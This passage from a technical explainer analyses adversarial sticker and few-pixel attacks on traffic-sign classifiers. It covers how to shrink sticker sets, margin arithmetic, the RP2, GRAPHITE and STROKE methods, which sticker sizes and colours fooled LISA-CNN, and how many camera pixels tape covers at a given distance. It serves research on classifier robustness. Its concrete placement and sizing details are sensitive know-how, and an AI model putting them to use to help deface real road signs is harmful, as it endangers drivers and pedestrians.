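- **Too late:** B has a true rate of only 55%, but it gets eight or more misreadings 10% of the time. The first tester would then leave A off and report a single sticker that works little more than half the time.

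Taking thirty photographs and requiring 24 misreadings cuts the chance of the error with B from 10% to 0.4%. It hardly helps with D, which still fails 15% of the time because a misreading rate of 85% is so close to the 80% pass mark. Getting that failure rate below 5% would take roughly 140 photographs per test. A tester with limited time would do better to treat results close to the pass mark as undecided and take more photographs only for those.

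Small errors also add up over several tests. The second tester reaches D in a single round only if BCD, CD and D all pass, and with ten photographs each, the chance of that is about 64%. Extra rounds give the tester another chance to remove a sticker that wrongly went back, but testing B alone a second time raises the chance that it passes at least once by luck from 10% to 19%. The tester can avoid this by keeping the earlier result or combining all the photographs of the same set. The final set also needs a test with new photographs, because the tester kept it for doing well and its measured success rate is probably a little too high.

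Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, dealt with the same difficulty in simulations of elevators, a wheeled robot and a robot arm, where the same test can fail on one run and pass on the next. They usually ran each shortened test 30 times and accepted it if the original failure looked similar and was still about as frequent. They measured frequency by the odds of failure, meaning the chance that the failure occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't, and allowed the original test's odds to be at most 1.68 times the shortened test's.

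This rule would be much stricter for the stickers than a pass mark of 80%. The full set succeeds in 95% of photographs, which is odds of 19 to 1. ABC succeeds in 93%, or about 13 to 1, which is close enough to the full set. AB succeeds in 88%, or about 7 to 1, so C would have to go back on the sign.

Even with 30 runs per test, repeated reductions gave different results. Valle and colleagues tried three algorithms on three robot circuits, repeating each combination ten times. For every combination, the ten reductions ended with ten different numbers of waypoints, the points along the robot's route. For the elevators, the team also compared 10, 20, 30 and 40 runs per test. More runs generally took more time, but they found no significant improvement in how far the tests shrank or how reliably the tests reproduced the failure. However, they made only five reductions for each setting, too few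 to rule out a moderate benefit.

Surprisingly, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. According to the team, this is because removing hours of elevator traffic also removes random events that can change the simulation's course. A sticker attack has no such sequence of events, so removing a sticker could make the attack more reliable only if that sticker had been weakening the others.

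### What the removals reveal about the classifier

If the tests were reliable, each sticker in a one-minimal set is necessary as long as the others stay exactly as they are. The size of the set is also an upper limit on the smallest number of stickers that works for that sign, classifier and set of viewing conditions. If the reduction ends with two stickers, a single sticker might still work in a place that the original set never covered.

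The result depends on what the tester counts as one unit. Zeller reduced the Mozilla page by lines first and then by characters, which shortened the one remaining line to the SELECT tag alone. A tester could likewise cut a two-inch strip of tape into eight quarter-inch pieces and remove them one by one. Three of the eight pieces might be enough to cause the misreading, but the tester can't find this out by removing only whole stickers.

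The success rates of smaller sets can show whether stickers reinforce each other, provided that the tester keeps the results for each photograph. In the example, A works in 40% of photographs, B in 55% and the pair in 88%. The pair's rate is higher than the 73% expected if A and B worked independently, but this does not prove reinforcement. If A mostly works from the left and B mostly from the right, the two could cover up to 95% of the photographs without it. Clear evidence would be a spot from which A and B each fail alone but succeed together. The classifier's scores, if available, show reinforcement more directly, because the tester can see how far each sticker lowers the margin even when the answer stays correct, but a car's dashboard shows only the final answer.

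Removing stickers can't replace a control test with the same sticker in other places, and it doesn't show which parts of a clean sign the classifier normally uses. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) comes closer to answering that second question, but for neural networks that read program code. It uses delta debugging to delete as much of the code as possible without changing the network's prediction, which helps show what the prediction depends on. The equivalent for a 35 mph sign would be to cover more and more of it while the classifier still reads 35. The part left uncovered might not be where a strip of tape would most affect the classifier's reading.

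## Why a change to very few pixels can change the answer

A strip of tape changes only a few of the pixels a classifier receives, and the answer changes only if those few push the margin below zero. The number of pixels needed is easiest to calculate for a classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels.

### The calculation for a weighted sum

Take a black-and-white picture whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score for each sign type. The difference between two such scores is again a weighted sum, so the margin over the best wrong type looks like this, where *b* is a constant:

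margin = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Changing one pixel by an amount *d* changes the margin by its weight times *d* and leaves the other terms alone. If no pixel can change by more than *c*, a single pixel can lower the margin by at most *c* times the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. An attacker who may alter *k* pixels does best to pick the ones with the largest weights:

largest possible drop = *c* × (sum of the *k* largest absolute weights)

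Suppose the margin is 1.9, *c* is 1 and the largest absolute weights are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Changing three pixels can lower the margin by at most 1.6, to 0.3, so the classifier still reads the sign correctly. Changing four can lower it by 2.0, to −0.1, which changes the answer. An attacker who knows the weights can find the minimum number of pixels by sorting the weights by absolute value, without step-by-step removal.

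The drop is this large only if each pixel can change by the full range in the direction that lowers the margin. A mid-grey pixel can change by only 0.5, so four of them would lower the margin by at most 1.0. Black tape on white paint is a good choice because turning white to black uses the full range, but the range is narrower on a real sign. If dirty paint registers as 0.8 and tape as 0.1, *c* is 0.7, and the same four pixels lower the margin by only 1.4.

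In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested an older attack that ignores the valid range of pixel values. The attack fooled the image classifier VGG-16 almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but some of the new values were darker than black or brighter than white. When they moved those values back into the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%.

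Random positions are much less effective. Suppose the picture has 32 by 32 pixels and the other 1,020 weights are all about 0.05 in size, half positive and half negative. Random black and white dots would raise the margin about as often as they lower it, so their effects would mostly cancel out. A hundred of them would typically shift it by about 0.5 either way, because the total grows with the square root of their number. A hundred well-chosen changes to these pixels would lower it by 5. This fits McAfee's finding that randomly placed stickers did not fool its webcam classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack by Modas's team fooled four networks on every image, while random black and white values in about the same number of places fooled them on 9.6% to 18.2%.

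The same formula applies to faint changes across the whole picture. All the weights in the example add up to 53, so changing every pixel by 3.6% of the range would also change the answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that such attacks work because many tiny changes add up to a large one. A few-pixel attack instead depends on a few weights being unusually large. If every weight were 0.05, the attacker would need 39 pixels instead of four.

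### From weights to gradients

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. The closest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Gradients differ from picture to picture, and they shift when any pixel changes. Going from white to black is a large change, so the gradient may predict its effect badly.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how poorly the gradient predicts the effect of changing a pixel. The researchers stopped a search for few-pixel attacks partway and compared the predicted effect of changing each further pixel with the true effect. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which makes the predicted sizes useless. The gradient was a little better at choosing a pixel's new colour.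 On these networks, it picked the best of the eight most extreme colours in 15% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

The assumption that pixel effects add up held much better. When the search altered one new pixel and restored an old one, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. The formula's sum therefore still describes small steps fairly well, but the attacker has to measure each pixel's contribution by running the network.

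*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) searched images of handwritten digits for single pixels that could change a network's answer. One image had one such pixel out of 784, and another had 47. Some pairs of pixels also changed the answer although neither pixel did so alone, as one would expect if each pixel removes part of the margin and the effects add up.

Stronger evidence counts against the linear account as a full explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of possible pictures, and the account assumes that a picture and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. So for a deep network, the formula explains why changing a few pixels can be enough, but it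 can't predict how many are needed.

### Why a 35 is close to an 85

A 35 mph sign and an 85 mph sign differ only in the first digit, so everything else on them should add about equally to the classifier's two scores and have little effect on the difference between them. On a digital clock, an 8 is a 3 with the two left bars also lit. German signs have the same weakness. *Defuse* (2021) lists GTSRB sign types that include limits of 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 and 80 km/h, which differ only in the first digit.

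Black tape can add strokes to a digit but can't remove any. On a digital clock, 8 and 9 are the only other digits that contain every bar of a 3, and no American road has a speed limit of 95. If the tape worked by adding the missing strokes of another digit, 85 was the only speed limit it could have produced from 35. But the digits a classifier confuses don't always look alike to people. McAfee's stickers made its webcam classifier read 35 as 45, and a 4 lacks two of the 3's bars.

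Several experiments suggest that classifiers, too, confuse similar types more easily:

- Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, could often turn a cat into a dog by changing one pixel, but hardly ever into a car.
- In *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022), a defended classifier under attack sometimes read 65 mph as 55. The researchers put this down to the likeness of 5 and 6. The attack changed pixels across the whole image.
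- *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), another version of the paper by Eykholt's team, gives the two highest confidences for a stop sign with stickers. In 12 of 15 views the classifier read it as a limit of 80, and in nine of those the runner-up was 70 or 100. The runner-up's confidence was usually 3% or less, though, so it was close only in comparison with the other types.

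A classifier can read clean signs reliably even when the sign types look similar. The classifiers in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) chose among eight German speed limits and read between 98% and 99.6% of clean signs correctly. Even with that accuracy, a classifier's margin can depend on a small part of the picture.

### Hiding evidence and adding it

A mark can lower the margin by reducing the correct score, raising a wrong one, or both. In the invented stop sign example, the sticker lowered the score for "stop" from 4.0 to 2.5 and raised the score for "speed limit 45" from 2.0 to 3.0. The first change alone would have left a margin of 0.5, and the second a margin of 1.0. Together they lowered the margin to −0.5, so the classifier misread the sign.

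Hiding part of a sign helps the attacker only if that part raises the correct type's score more than its rival's. A white sticker over the right side of a 3 hides strokes that an 8 also has, so both scores should fall and the margin between them might hardly change. A black mark in the gap on the left is much better because it hides white space that distinguishes the 3 from an 8 and adds a stroke that an 8 has.

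The confidence in the wrong answer is some evidence of which effect dominates. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Su and colleagues searched for pixels that raised the confidence in one chosen wrong type, and successful attacks raised it to 65% to 79% on average. On ImageNet they only tried to lower the confidence in the right answer, and confidence in the winning wrong answer averaged 23%. Part of the gap probably comes from ImageNet having a thousand types while CIFAR-10 has only ten.

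Plain stickers may work mostly by hiding evidence. Etim and Szefer found that when their black and white rectangles fooled LISA-CNN, its answer was most often "pedestrian crossing", whatever the original sign. A rectangle doesn't look much like a pedestrian, so this may be the network's default answer when the evidence for other signs is hidden.

Computed pixel changes, by contrast, can resemble the wrong answer. Modas and colleagues noticed that when their attack made a network label another animal a deer, the altered pixels often lay around the head like antlers. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people viewed handwritten digits that a network misread because of altered pixels, and guessed the network's wrong answer. Their guesses were better than chance for 89% of participants and 73% of images. The experimenters had told them to look for a second digit, so this doesn't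 mean that they would have misread the digits themselves.

### The smallest numbers found on digital images

Finding the fewest pixels that change a network's answer is computationally hard, and no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly for a large image. Better searches have lowered some of the published pixel counts.

The one-pixel attack by Su's team starts with 400 random guesses, each a position and a colour. It combines the guesses to make new ones, keeps whichever score better, and repeats this up to 100 times. It uses only the network's confidences. On CIFAR-10 pictures that three networks had read correctly, changing one of the 1,024 pixels changed the answer in 23% to 35% of cases. The better-known figures of 64% to 73% come from a noisier version of CIFAR-10.

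SparseFool applies the formula almost directly. It treats the boundary between two answers as flat, changes the value with the largest weight as far as the valid range allows, and moves on to the next largest. Because the boundary is curved, it recalculates the weights and starts again if necessary. It is fast but doesn't always find the fewest pixels. On CIFAR-10 it needed a median of 11 to 13. The one-pixel search needed about two when Modas's team let it add pixels until it succeeded.

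*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count of changes with a smooth approximation that it can reduce directly using gradients. It also cancels the smallest changes at every step, more aggressively while the network is misreading the picture. It counts colour values, three per pixel, so 12 changes could affect from 4 to 12 pixels. Pictures that the network misread before any change count as zero, which lowers the median counts.

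The attack in the 2026 study on gradients alters a fixed number of pixels and keeps swapping some for others. It uses the gradient to pick each swap to try, but accepts the swap only if running the network shows an improvement. When the researchers made it accept every swap, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the pictures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | ImageNet (mostly 224 × 224) |
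|---|---|---|
| One-pixel, 2017 | 1 pixel fools 23–35% | 1 pixel fools 16% |
| SparseFool, 2018 | Median of 11–13 pixels | Median of 0.14–0.29% of pixels |
| σ-zero, 2024 | Median of 11–32 colour values | Median of 3–23 colour values |
| Gradient-guided swaps, 2026 | 5 pixels leave 6.0% read correctly, 10 leave 0.1% | 20 pixels leave 17.2% read correctly, 50 leave 3.3% |

The rows can't be compared directly because the networks differ. The 2026 figures are for ordinary networks, whereas most of the networks behind the σ-zero medians were trained against attacks. Training with few-pixel attacks can make a large difference. One CIFAR-10 network trained that way still classified 58% of the pictures correctly after the 2026 attack had changed 20 pixels.

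Changing a few pixels can also make a classifier misread traffic signs. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) resized GTSRB signs to 224 by 224 pixels and altered 600 of them, about 1.2%. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 0.3%, while a network trained against such attacks was still 85.4% accurate. In a 32 by 32 image, the same share is 12 pixels. With 12 pixels altered, networks trained against such attacks in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) were between 43.2% and 77.6% accurate.

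### Why scattered pixels do not make usable stickers

On a sign 76 cm across, the 600 pixels in the GTSRB attack would be dots about 3.4 mm wide, each with its own colour and position. Together they would cover only the area of a square with 8.3 cm sides, but someone would have to stick up to 600 separate pieces on the sign.

The dots would also have to line up with the camera's pixels. Su's team changed their ImageNet pictures after resizing them and saved them without compression, so each altered pixel reached the network intact. The image of a real sticker has to go through the lens and the resizing first. Suppose a black square exactly covers the pixel with a weight of 0.6, lowering the margin by 0.6. If the car moves and the picture shifts by half a pixel sideways and downwards, the square covers a quarter of each of four pixels. If the other three have weights of 0.05 in the same direction,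 the margin drops by only (0.6 + 3 × 0.05) / 4, or about 0.19. Small marks blur even more when the sign is farther away.

Few-pixel attacks are usually made for one picture and one network. When Modas's team tested SparseFool's altered pictures on networks other than the one used to make them, the success rates were between 8% and 28%. Someone putting stickers on a sign needs marks that work in many camera frames, and often on a network they can't inspect.

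Grouping the pixels together solves part of the problem, and on digital images it weakens the attack surprisingly little. In *Sparse-PGD*, 200 scattered pixels reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0% on a subset of ImageNet, and a single square of 14 by 14 pixels reduced it to 1.7%. On GTSRB, the targeted attack by Zimmer and colleagues succeeded 83.3% of the time with single pixels, 88.4% with blocks of size 2 and 75.5% with blocks of size 4. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) minimises the number of groups instead of the number of pixels, which is closer to counting stickers.

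The square in *Sparse-PGD* could have a different colour in each of its 196 pixels. A piece of tape has one colour, and it changes every pixel it covers, including those where that colour raises the margin. It works only where its colour lowers the margin at most of the pixels it covers.

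## How the position and size of a sticker are computed

A plain sticker has only one colour, so its effect on a classifier depends largely on its position and size. A white-box attacker can calculate promising positions from the model's gradients, while a black-box attacker has to try different positions and sizes and check the classifier's output. Eykholt's team calculated positions with Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), while Etim and Szefer moved plain rectangles across pictures of signs.

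### The sum that RP2 minimises

RP2 starts from photographs of a sign and searches for a change of colour that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. It does this by making the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over *i* of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here δ is the change made to each pixel and M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros as large as the picture. Multiplying δ by the mask cancels the change wherever the mask is zero. The mask can therefore limit the attack to the sign, or to a few regions where stickers will go.

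λ‖M·δ‖ is the size penalty. It measures how much the colours inside the mask change overall, and λ is a number that the attacker sets. A larger λ leads to a fainter change.

The non-printability score (NPS) steers the colours towards ones that a printer can produce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances between that pixel's colour and each printable colour. With a printer that can make only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey pixel (0.5) scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey pixel (0.9) scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a black or white pixel scores zero.

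J is the loss, which measures how far the classifier f is from giving the chosen answer y*. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the confidence in that answer. In the invented stop sign example, the sticker raised the confidence in "speed limit 45" from 11% to 57%, which lowered this loss from 2.2 to 0.56.

RP2 averages the loss over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Suppose that with one sticker, the classifier gives the chosen answer a confidence of 99% in two photographs and 1% in a third, while with another sticker it gives 60% in all three. The average loss is 1.54 for the first sticker and 0.51 for the second, so minimising it favours the sticker that works in every photograph. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, the earlier version of the paper, uses photographs taken from various distances and angles. The 2018 version adds simulated views, made by cropping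 and distorting the photographs and changing their brightness. Tᵢ distorts the sticker to match each picture, so that it tilts and shrinks with the sign.

Adam, a standard optimiser, minimises the sum. It calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the sum, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats this many times.

Once the mask is drawn, the largest area that the stickers can cover is fixed, and the calculation only fills in the colours. The sum has no term for the number of stickers or their area, so whether the result is small depends on how the mask was made.

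### Why L1 concentrates change and L2 spreads it

Different ways of measuring the size of a change lead to very different stickers. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes of all pixels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Take a picture with two pixels, A and B. Changing A by some amount lowers the margin by 0.6 times that amount, and changing B lowers it by 0.3 times the amount. The attacker needs to lower the margin by 0.3. Three of the possible ways are:

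| Change to A | Change to B | Drop in margin | L1 size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing A alone gives the smallest L1 size of all possible solutions, and the mixture in the middle row gives the smallest L2 size. Under L1, each further bit of change adds the same amount however much a pixel has already changed, so the size is smallest when all the change goes into the pixel with the largest effect. L2 squares each change, so large changes add disproportionately more. Raising A from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09 to the sum of squares, while removing the 0.2 from B subtracts only 0.04.

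With thousands of pixels, an L1 penalty produces a few strong changes, while an L2 penalty changes nearly every pixel a little. Minimising the number of changed pixels directly is very hard, so L1 is the most common substitute, and Modas and colleagues note that it gives the same solution under some conditions. *EAD* (2017), an attack on digital images, combines the two penalties in one calculation.

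### Two calculations with a person in between

RP2 uses both norms. In the 2018 version, Eykholt's team assumed that some parts of a sign matter less to the classifier's correct reading and are easier to attack, and looked for them like this:

1. Let the mask cover the whole sign and minimise the sum with an L1 penalty. The change gathers in the regions where it has the most effect.
2. Look at the resulting picture and draw a new mask, in the shape of stickers, over those regions.
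3. Minimise the sum again with an L2 penalty, using only the new mask. Print the result, cut it out and stick it on the sign.

Switching to L2 for the last step makes sense because the new mask already limits the change to a few regions. Another L1 penalty could leave isolated dots inside those regions, but the attacker needs solid pieces.

A person has to carry out step 2 because L1 favors changing few pixels but doesn't group them into a few pieces. Ten changed pixels count the same whether they form one bar or lie scattered across the sign. According to *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* (2020), the mask "needs some expert knowledge and manual intervention." Eykholt's team also chose some mask shapes for their appearance, making them look like graffiti.

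This makes the positions hard to reproduce. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* reports that the code for finding them is not public, and uses the positions that Eykholt's team published for stop signs. Two people could start from the same L1 picture and draw different masks, and neither would know whether a smaller one would have worked. An RP2 result is therefore an upper limit on the size needed, like the result of a reduction experiment, but unlike that result it doesn't guarantee that every sticker is necessary. Removing the stickers one at a time would be a simple way to check.

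Researchers still use RP2 as a test. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) computed RP2 attacks against GTSRB-CNN and tried them on four other networks trained only on clean signs. The attacks transferred in part, reducing the networks' accuracy on German signs from 96–99% when the signs were clean to 50–67% when they were altered.

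### Trying every position

Etim and Szefer needed neither gradients nor a hand-drawn mask. They took one Street View picture each of a stop, a yield and a merge sign, which LISA-CNN read correctly with confidences of 85%, 89% and 77%. They then searched as follows:

1. Mark the area of each sign and keep only the region that all three have in common, so that a sticker placed there fits on any of them.
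2. Choose a colour, black or white, and a size. Each side of the rectangle ran from 5% to 50% of the sign in steps of 5, which gives 100 sizes.
3. Paste the rectangle at the same spot on all three signs and record the classifier's confidence in any wrong answer.
4. Repeat this across the common region, and keep the spot with the highest average.

They did the same with pairs of stickers, in all four orders of black and white.

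The search favours confident errors rather than small stickers. Requiring the same spot on every sign also makes the task harder than it would be for an attacker targeting one sign. An octagon, a triangle pointing down and a diamond overlap mostly in the middle, so the search could not try the edges of the stop sign.

Etim and Szefer give neither the number of pictures the classifier had to process nor the distance between neighbouring positions, so the total can only be estimated roughly. If a sign fills a 32 by 32 picture and the rectangle moves one pixel at a time, a rectangle of 3 by 8 pixels has 30 × 25 = 750 positions. All 100 sizes together have about 59,000 positions, which means about 350,000 classifications for three signs and two colours. The limited common region would reduce this somewhat. Placing two stickers independently would turn the 750 positions for one sticker into more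 than half a million for a pair.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested such a search on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. They moved ready-made patterned patches across ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels and ran a classifier more than 100 million times. With one of the patterns, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in a random position made the classifier misread 39% of the photographs. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with a twenty-fifth of the area, did so for 69% when it was in the best position for each photograph. Some gain is expected, because a search over thousands of positions has many chances to succeed, but this gain is large. The runs were enough to test every position for at most about 1% of the 1.5 million combinations of photograph, pattern and size.

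### The sizes that worked

Etim and Szefer give an average confidence for each size, but not how many of the three signs the classifier misread. Their separate results for the best stickers help to work this out. With the best white sticker, the classifier misread the stop sign with 37.79% confidence and the merge sign with 90.49%, but read the yield sign correctly. The reported average of 42.76% is the sum of the two divided by three, so a correctly read sign counts as zero.

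It follows that one misread sign can raise the average to 33.3% at most, and two can raise it to 66.7%. Any higher figure requires another misread sign. The smallest rectangles that pass each limit are:

| Minimum number of signs misread | One black sticker | One white sticker |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% by 25% (average 13%) | 5% by 15% (average 20%) |
| Two | 15% by 40% (average 36%) | 30% by 20% (average 38%) |
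| All three | 25% by 50% (average 72%) | None |

Smaller stickers might make the classifier misread two or three signs with low confidence, but the averages wouldn't show it. The results Etim and Szefer list for each sign show that the classifier misread all three signs with a pair of stickers, one black and one white, each 10% by 50%. Together they cover a tenth of the rectangle around the sign, while the single black sticker in the last row covers an eighth.

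On a stop sign 76 cm across, the smallest white sticker would measure about 4 by 11 cm, and the smallest black one about 8 by 19 cm. The white sticker covers 0.75% of the rectangle around the sign. A white square measuring 10% of the rectangle's width by 10% of its height is larger but has no result in the table, presumably because it caused no signs to be misread. A narrow strip can therefore be more effective than a larger square.

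For the highest average confidence, much larger stickers were best:

| Sign | One black sticker, 40% by 50% | One white sticker, 25% by 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Pedestrian crossing", 87% | "Speed limit 25", 38% |
| Yield | "Pedestrian crossing", 65% | Read correctly |
| Merge | "Pedestrian crossing", 88% | "Pedestrian crossing", 90% |
| Average | 80% | 43% |

The black sticker covers a fifth of the rectangle around the sign, so it is hardly a minimal attack. The best pair of white stickers also failed to make the classifier misread the yield sign, probably because an American yield sign is white in the middle, where the common region lies. A white sticker there can hide the red lettering but changes almost nothing else.

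### Why black and white behaved differently

With one black sticker, the average confidence in the wrong answer generally rose with size, from 13% for the smallest sticker that worked to 80% for the best. It sometimes dipped, as when widening the sticker from 25% by 50% to 30% by 50% lowered the average from 72% to 66%. Etim and Szefer attribute the rise to bigger stickers hiding more of the sign.

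That can't be the whole explanation, because a white sticker of the same size hides just as much. With one white sticker, the average rose quickly to about 32% and then fell.

For 60 of the 100 white sizes, the average is close to 32%, between 31% and 32.5%. Three times that is 93% to 97.5%, as expected if the classifier misread one sign with about 95% confidence and read the other two correctly. That sign is probably the merge sign, which the classifier read with the lowest confidence to begin with and misread with the highest confidence in the separate results. Only six white sizes have an average above 33.3%, the most that one misread sign can produce, so the classifier must have misread a second sign at those sizes. The rise and fall for white stickers may therefore come largely from one picture.

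Why the confidence fell again for large white stickers is less clear. There are at least two plausible reasons:

- A large rectangle fits in fewer places. A small one can go wherever it does most damage, but one that is half as wide and half as tall as the sign also covers pixels where white helps the correct answer.
- A merge sign is a yellow diamond with a black symbol. Once white has covered the symbol, the rest could belong to any of several warning signs that LISA-CNN knows, and its confidence may be divided among them.

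Black stickers might avoid dividing the classifier's confidence because they leave a dark shape in the middle, like the symbol on a pedestrian crossing sign. The classifier read all three signs with the best black sticker as "pedestrian crossing", but it also read the merge sign with the best white sticker that way, which counts against this idea. A lower average doesn't mean that the classifier had returned to the right answer, since it could be just as wrong but less sure.

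All of these results come from three pictures and one small classifier. Etim and Szefer chose the sticker positions using the same three pictures on which they report the results, so the figures probably overstate how well the stickers work. Testing on a second set of photographs of the same signs would have been a useful check. They also added the rectangles digitally, so the tests did not include the effects of printing, glare or camera blur. Three signs are far too few to support their claim that the stickers can cause any street sign to be misclassified, especially as the white stickers failed on one of the three.

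### Faster ways to search

*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) automates the step that RP2 leaves to a person. Its white-box method works like Carlini and Wagner's pixel removal, but it removes four small squares at a time and tests the attack in 100 simulated views. It stops when it can no longer find an alteration that produces the chosen answer in at least 80 of them.

The team tried the removal method on 90 combinations of a German sign and a wrong answer. It reached the 80% mark in 84 of them, and the average mask covered 8.8% of the picture. For comparison, they placed a single square covering 6.9% of the picture in the four corners and the centre, and computed its colours there. This reached the mark in only 4 of the 90 combinations and took 100,000 runs of the model on average, compared with about 40,000 for the removal method.

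Feng's team used a different order of steps for attackers who see only the classifier's final answer. They first digitally laid a picture of the wanted sign over the real one, so that the classifier gave the wanted answer, and then cut away as much of the overlay as possible. To decide what to cut first, they removed each piece alone and measured how much the success rate dropped. After the cutting, they adjusted the remaining colours to make the attack work in more views. The method found an attack for all 1,806 combinations of sign and wrong answer, with an average size of 16.6% of the picture and about 126,000 queries (pictures submitted to the classifier).

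The team also proved that finding the smallest mask is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. The sizes of their masks, too, are therefore only upper limits on the smallest possible size. The method also does not limit the number of pieces or require each piece to have a single colour.

An attacker who can see the classifier's confidences can place plain rectangles with far fewer queries than an exhaustive search needs. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) adds thin rotated rectangles one at a time, each time trying 25 random candidates and keeping the one that most lowers the confidence in the right answer. Once the rectangles cover a set share of the picture, the method tries to replace them one at a time with better ones. On ImageNet photographs, with a nominal limit of 2% of the picture, this changed the answer of a common network, ResNet-50,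 in 98.4% of cases after an average of about 800 queries. When the attack had to produce one chosen wrong answer, it succeeded in only 43% of cases and needed about 7,500 queries.

Covering a small area can take many stickers. Each rectangle in the untargeted attack was 24 pixels long and 2 wide, or about 0.1% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, so covering 2% of the picture takes around twenty of them.

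A white-box attacker can also shift a patch step by step while computing its colours. Rao, Stutz and Schiele did this on German signs in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020). After adjusting the colours at each step, they tried moving the patch up, down, left and right, and kept the best move if it increased the classifier's error. This requires four extra runs of the classifier per step, or one if only a single random direction is tried. The patch can get stuck where every small move weakens the attack, so they restarted it from several positions.

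### What each method needs and how small its results are

| Method | What the attacker needs | Runs of the model | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | The whole model, photographs and a person to draw the mask | Not reported | Depends on the hand-drawn mask |
| Exhaustive search, Etim and Szefer | Confidences | Not reported | One sticker, from 0.75% (at least one sign misread) to 12.5% (all three) of the rectangle around the sign |
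| Removing squares, Feng and colleagues | The whole model | About 40,000 | 8.8% of the picture |
| Cutting an overlay, Feng and colleagues | Final answers only | About 126,000 | 16.6% of the picture |
| Adding rectangles, Gupta and colleagues | Confidences | About 800 | Nominally 2% of the picture, in many pieces, on photographs of other objects |

Some of the smallest results come from attackers who know less about the model, because they set themselves easier tasks. Etim and Szefer accepted any wrong answer in a single picture of each sign, while Feng's team required one particular answer in dozens of simulated views.

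*GRAPHITE* also reports results without the requirement that the overlay attack work in most of the simulated views. The attack still succeeded for 92.2% of the combinations. The average overlay size fell from 16.6% to 10.5% of the picture, and the average number of queries fell from about 126,000 to 566.

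## When a small mark survives real conditions and a large one does not

An attack can fail in more ways on a real road than in simulated views. Someone has to print the mark or make it from tape, and stick it in the right place. Its image then passes through the lens, the camera's processing, the detector and the resizing before it reaches the classifier.

A short strip of black tape loses little at several of these stages because it has one colour and a simple shape, while a finely detailed pattern can lose almost everything. But large marks can be simple too, and when researchers compared sizes, the larger mark usually worked more often.

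### How many pixels a strip of tape covers

Assume a camera that takes pictures 1,280 pixels wide and has a horizontal view of 50 degrees. At a distance *d*, the picture covers a width of 2 × *d* × tan 25°. At 30 m this is 28 m, so each metre gets about 46 pixels. Doubling the distance halves the number of pixels:

| Distance | Sign, 24 inches wide | Strip, 2 inches long | Strip, 0.75 inches wide | Width of one pixel on the sign |
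|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 84 pixels | 7.0 pixels | 2.6 pixels | 0.7 cm |
| 30 m | 28 pixels | 2.3 pixels | 0.9 pixels | 2.2 cm |
| 60 m | 14 pixels | 1.2 pixels | 0.4 pixels | 4.4 cm |

At 60 m, the strip has an area of about half a pixel. The camera blends its black with the white paint around it, so at best one pixel turns grey, and if the strip falls across several pixels, each darkens only slightly. A strip half as long and half as wide would already fade this much at 30 m.

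The digits also become harder to read with distance. A 3 that measures 6 by 10 inches spans about 7 by 12 pixels at 30 m, but only 3.5 by 6 at 60 m. At that distance, the gap that distinguishes it from an 8 is only about a pixel wide, so a camera too far away to detect the tape probably can't read the digit reliably either.

Even with this limit, a passing car's camera captures plenty of usable frames. The strip is at least two pixels long once the car is within about 35 m, and a sign 3 m to the side of the camera leaves the picture at about 6 m. At 35 mph, the car covers the distance between those points in 1.8 seconds, or about 55 frames at 30 frames per second.

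Getting closer than about 26 m doesn't help much, because the sign is then more than 32 pixels wide and a classifier whose input is 32 by 32 pixels discards the extra detail.

### Fine detail disappears first

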